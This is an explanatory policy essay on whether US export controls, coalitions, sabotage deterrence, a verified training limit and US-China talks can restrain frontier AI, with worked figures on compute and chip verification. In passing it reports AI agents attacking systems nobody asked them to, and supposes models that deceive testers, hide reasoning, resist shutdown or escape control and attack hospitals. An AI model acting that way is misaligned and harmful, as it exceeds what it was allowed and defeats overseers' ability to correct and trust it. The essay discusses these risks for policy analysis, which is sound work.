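Export controls cannot permanently deny China a capability that takes less compute each year. If the compute requirement fell sixfold annually, China would close a tenfold gap in 16 months, even if it could neither import nor make any more chips and 9% of those it had failed each year. That is only about a month longer than if no chips failed. To keep the gap from closing at all, the United States would have to shrink China's stock as fast as the requirement fell, which no restriction on sales can do. China would have to lose five-sixths of its chips every year, or two-thirds if the requirement fell only threefold.

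The United States has more influence over the Gulf states because the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have no domestic supplier like Huawei. US export licences therefore largely determine how much advanced hardware they can add. But refusing a licence would not affect the chips they already have, or stop them from running a better open-weight model on those chips next year.

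## What lasting capacity abroad means for cooperation and agreements

If Chinese developers can build a dangerous AI system while eight months behind, the United States cannot prevent it by refusing to build one itself, and China could not prevent an American one that way either. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) therefore argues that a one-sided slowdown does not work, whatever its motive.

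An American halt could still slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American papers and models. Without that help, they would eventually close a tenfold compute gap, but it might take them about a year longer.

To prevent the system altogether, the United States would need China to agree not to build it, fear the consequences of building it, or be unable to build it. Export controls cannot make China permanently unable to build it, because the compute needed keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that strong chip controls and very good security around model weights might make an agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term.

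### A democratic coalition that bargains from a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants democracies to stay ahead and negotiate from that position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed a coalition that would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing.

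Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* returned to the idea in June 2026. According to The Decoder, he called for democracies to share supply chains, deny adversaries access to them and tighten chip controls. Anthropic has also described two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened controls on compute and disrupted distillation. In the other, they did not, and China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong.

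The coalition has less to offer China than this plan assumes. A government that mainly wants AI for surveillance at home can already run good enough models on its own chips, so it has little reason to trade those chips for a share of someone else's.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) added a call for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

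An eight-month lead is too short to provide Amodei's extra year or two if only the democracies slow down. If American companies worked at half speed while China kept its pace, China would draw level after 16 months. The American companies would have made eight months of ordinary progress by then, so slowing down would have gained them eight months. If they worked at a quarter of normal speed, China would draw level sooner, but the gain would be the same, because it always equals the lead. Cutting off rented chips might add only two or three months, and restrictions on model outputs are hard to enforce. The extra year or two therefore probably depends on China slowing down too.

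*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in Amodei's view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The Toda Peace Institute objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies cannot govern them alone. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body with the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

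### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seems close to dominance, since waiting could leave the state at the rival's mercy. The state might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or data centres, and finally bomb them. If every government expects this, none gains by racing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading powers are already in this situation.

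A country can sabotage a data centre without having the best AI, so a country that is behind can still deter the leader. The strategy therefore suits lasting Chinese capacity better than one that requires China to give up. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and that they build large data centres far from cities so that a mistake or an attack would kill fewer people.

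But each side has to know when the other is close. A rival can easily see a site with 100,000 H100s, but not an algorithm that makes the site ten times more useful. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Even a successful attack might only delay the work, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could also start the war that the strategy is meant to avoid.

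### A verified limit on training

Researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Countries would move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s would need almost six years to perform 10^24 operations, so a smaller group could not break the ban quickly.

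The limit is on training, so people could keep using existing models. *The Closing Window*, which builds on the same draft, explains why. Training a model takes far more chips than running it, so inspectors are much more likely to find a training run. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor even small groups of chips, and the model's owner could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

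The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms and on training across scattered sites, since both would make the limit easier to evade. It would still need to deter violations with the threat of consequences, which *The Closing Window* says might include military force in extreme cases.

### How inspectors would check the limit

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then establish what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe methods that fit together roughly as follows:

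1. Each country declares its AI chips, with their type, owner and location. This becomes the register.
2. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
3. Monitors at chip factories add each new chip to the register before it is shipped.
4. Each data centre records what its chips do. Inspectors repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether it matches the records.
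5. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared sites, and staff can report violations.

In the fourth step, inspectors have to account for nearly all the chips' work. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s provide 240 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 95% of those hours, the rest would still be enough for about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro and 15 times the limit in the draft treaty. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, they would have to account for 99.7%.

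A simpler method is to make large training runs physically difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If the outside connection carried 100 megabits per second, writing 100,000 tokens of text a second would use about 3% of it, but sending one full update of a model the size of V4-Pro would take about three days. Inspectors would not have to read anyone's code, but the limit would need a wide margin because developers could compress the updates or exchange them less often.

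Other evidence helps with undeclared sites:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a country could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and substations | Put chips in existing buildings or underground |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Share a site with a factory, or generate power on site |
| Sales and customs records | Chips missing from the register | Buy through smugglers |
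| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and missing researchers | Threaten staff and their families |

Satellites work well for finding large sites such as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. But Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread a training run across many small sites.

Inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, but most of the technical methods need years of development. One method would check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its answers, and the method would do little about the millions of chips already in use. If neither side trusted the monitoring, *The Closing Window* suggests that both could disconnect their chips and let the other side's inspectors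 confirm it. Disconnected chips would be much easier to check, but nobody could use them for AI.

### Why the first declaration is hard to verify

Every later check depends on the first list of chips being complete. Legally bought chips leave sales records, so most American stocks and the Gulf states' licensed purchases would be relatively easy to check. Smuggled chips often have no reliable records. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips in China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. If China declared 500,000, American inspectors could not tell from that estimate whether it had declared all of them or fewer than a third.

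The Chinese government may not know the true number either. It could order companies to register their chips, since selling them inside China is legal. But owners might fear that the list would reach American prosecutors or expose their suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for smuggled chips.

For Chinese-made chips, American inspectors would have to decide whether to believe the production records of Huawei and its suppliers. They could check how many wafers went into a factory, but the number of working chips also depends on the yield, the share of dies that work. If inspectors did not know whether the yield was 35% or 45%, they could not tell whether a batch of one million dies had produced 350,000 working chips or 450,000.

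Nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems. In 1992 North Korea declared its plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but chemical samples suggested that it had produced more than it admitted. Chips leave no comparable trace after they leave the factory.

Small errors matter because a country could cheat with only a small part of its stock. If China declared 1.8 million H100e and hid another 5%, the hidden chips would equal 90,000 H100s. The United States would be even harder to check in absolute terms, because 5% of its roughly 14 million H100e is 700,000. Both countries may also have chips at military sites that they will not let a rival inspect.

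### Why the time for an agreement is limited

*The Closing Window* (August 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, because several changes that make restraint harder are nearly impossible to reverse. Chips spread to more owners, developers learn to train across scattered sites, and better algorithms mean that inspectors have to find smaller clusters.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today, running for 100 days. With about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a secret project would need:

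| Years from now | Compute requirement falls threefold a year | Compute requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 chips, 140 megawatts | 100,000 chips, 140 megawatts |
| 2 | 11,000 chips, 16 megawatts | 2,800 chips, 4 megawatts |
| 4 | 1,200 chips, 1.7 megawatts | 77 chips, 0.1 megawatts |

The cluster in the first row would be hard to hide. After two years of sixfold progress, the cluster needed for the same project would fit inside an ordinary data centre, and after four it would use less power than a large supermarket. A developer who ran the project for a year instead of 100 days would need only about a quarter as many chips.

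The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would also become too loose over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 16 chips could train the same model within 100 days after about eight years. If they became six times as efficient each year, that would be possible after about five years. If restrictions on research reduced the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, the limit would last more than 20 years. The treaty therefore has to cover research as well as chips, even though research is harder to inspect.

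*The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. Few people can advance the best models, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them secretly. This approach would lose that advantage if AI could do the research, and AI already does a growing share of it at Anthropic.

No one knows exactly when it will be too late for a limit. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends cheap preparations now, such as keeping chips in large data centres, developing monitoring technology and preventing the spread of chipmaking tools. Governments could still decide against a limit later.

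### Would China cheat?

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret bioweapons programme. China could likewise sign an AI agreement and secretly break it. Its government controls the press and the courts, so a Chinese engineer who reported a secret cluster would take a much greater risk than an American who did the same. Chinese leaders also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement, since it left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied.

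An agreement can work even if cheating is possible, as long as the other side can detect it in time to respond. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s would need 500 days to train the model in the earlier example, which gives intelligence agencies more than a year to find the cluster. Two years later, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 56 days if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, or in 14 days if they became six times as efficient. An agreement that was safe when both countries signed it could therefore become unsafe even if neither country added chips.

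Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that this confidence can come from shared warning signs and enforceable limits instead of trust. The US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under their START nuclear treaties despite deep mistrust. However, chips are smaller, more numerous and easier to hide than missiles and bombers.

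### Would the leader have any reason to stop?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether this holds for the leading country depends on how much it expects to gain by winning and how likely it thinks a disaster is.

For example, suppose winning the race is worth 100 points, losing it costs 100, and stopping together is worth zero. The leader has an 80% chance of winning, so without any risk of disaster the race is worth 60 points to it. Now add a chance *p* of a disaster that costs both countries 1,000 points:

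value of racing = 60 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p

This is negative if *p* is above about 6%. If a disaster is only as bad as losing the race, the leader should keep racing unless *p* is above 38%. For the weaker country, which has a 20% chance of winning, racing is worse than stopping together, whatever the level of risk.

The numbers are invented, but they help explain why people who agree about the race disagree about whether to stop it. Amodei believes that companies can build powerful AI safely, which implies a low *p*. MIRI's researchers think the risk is much higher. Lasting Chinese capacity also makes racing less attractive, because the winner's advantage may be brief and the loser can still build the same dangerous system.

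The weaker country may object to the terms even if it wants to stop. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. A limit on training alone would leave it there, because the United States would keep its larger stock of chips and better models. If the limit allowed China to reach the current American level, China would have a stronger reason to sign, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

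### Do export controls help or hurt negotiations?

Export controls could persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold their country back, whatever it says about safety. They also encourage smuggling, which makes the first declaration harder to verify. But Scher and Thiergart point out that controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join an agreement.

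Controls also give the United States something to trade. Salib thinks it should threaten further restrictions ("throttling") to push China towards a mutual deal. In December 2026 Rhodium Group described two options, bargaining over the controls or enforcing them firmly, but considered a middle path more likely.

Some controls are more useful in a bargain than others. If the United States sold China a million chips in return for a promise to limit training, it could not take the chips back if China broke the promise. Access to rented chips is a safer concession because the United States can withdraw it, but China might value it less for the same reason.

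The US government announced its restrictions on remote access on 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. The two still reached an agreement on military AI, so new controls do not automatically end cooperation. The agreement required both sides to give up very little, though, and analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip rules would test a fragile détente.

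### US–China talks in late 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

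On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not limit what AI systems either country can train, and nobody has explained how each country would check that humans were involved in the other's decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military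 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent still called an American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Trump said the United States and China would "do some joint guardrails", a change of tone from September. The Chinese record of the meeting contains little more detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

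The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of military action. They have not agreed to count each other's chips, and nothing they have agreed to is close to a verified limit on training.

### What the Qiushi essay signals

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with what humans expect and could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

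The essay is evidence against the claim that Chinese officials see such risks as a purely Western concern. A party journal probably would not have printed the warning if the leadership had forbidden the subject, and Chinese officials who want cooperation can now cite the essay.

But as jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Chinese companies are pursuing the technology the essay warns about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

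Fear of losing control of AI could lead China to want a treaty, stricter rules for its own companies, or more chips so that it does not depend on American safety measures. An offer to declare data centres, admit inspectors or delay a Chinese model would be better evidence of a change.

### Shared safety methods and incident hotlines

The United States and China can cooperate on narrower problems without settling who is ahead. American developers usually reach a new capability first, so they will usually run into its problems first. If they find that a certain training method produces models that deceive their testers, they could warn Chinese laboratories, which could then avoid repeating the mistake. The warning would help both countries, because an uncontrolled model can attack computers anywhere.

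Sharing some safety methods would also help a rival compete. A better way to make a model follow instructions makes it more useful to an army, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous information. Governments could begin by sharing methods for testing whether a model hides its reasoning or resists being shut down, which reveal less about how to build a stronger model.

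Rival states might eventually test each other's models. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, which would prevent inspectors from copying the model and its owner from seeing everything about the test. The inspectors would also need proof that they were testing the model the owner actually used. Current chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and even a perfectly secure test is of limited use if researchers do not know how to test for the danger.

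An incident hotline is easier to set up. Suppose a group of American AI agents escapes its developer's control and begins attacking Chinese hospitals. China might think that the US government had ordered the attack. If the US used the hotline to warn China, China could disconnect the affected systems and would have less reason to retaliate. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

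The US–China channel still lacks details it needs to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments also need to decide what counts as a serious incident. A company may not know for days whether its agents have escaped or been stolen, and a government may hesitate to report an accident that would reveal how capable its newest model is.
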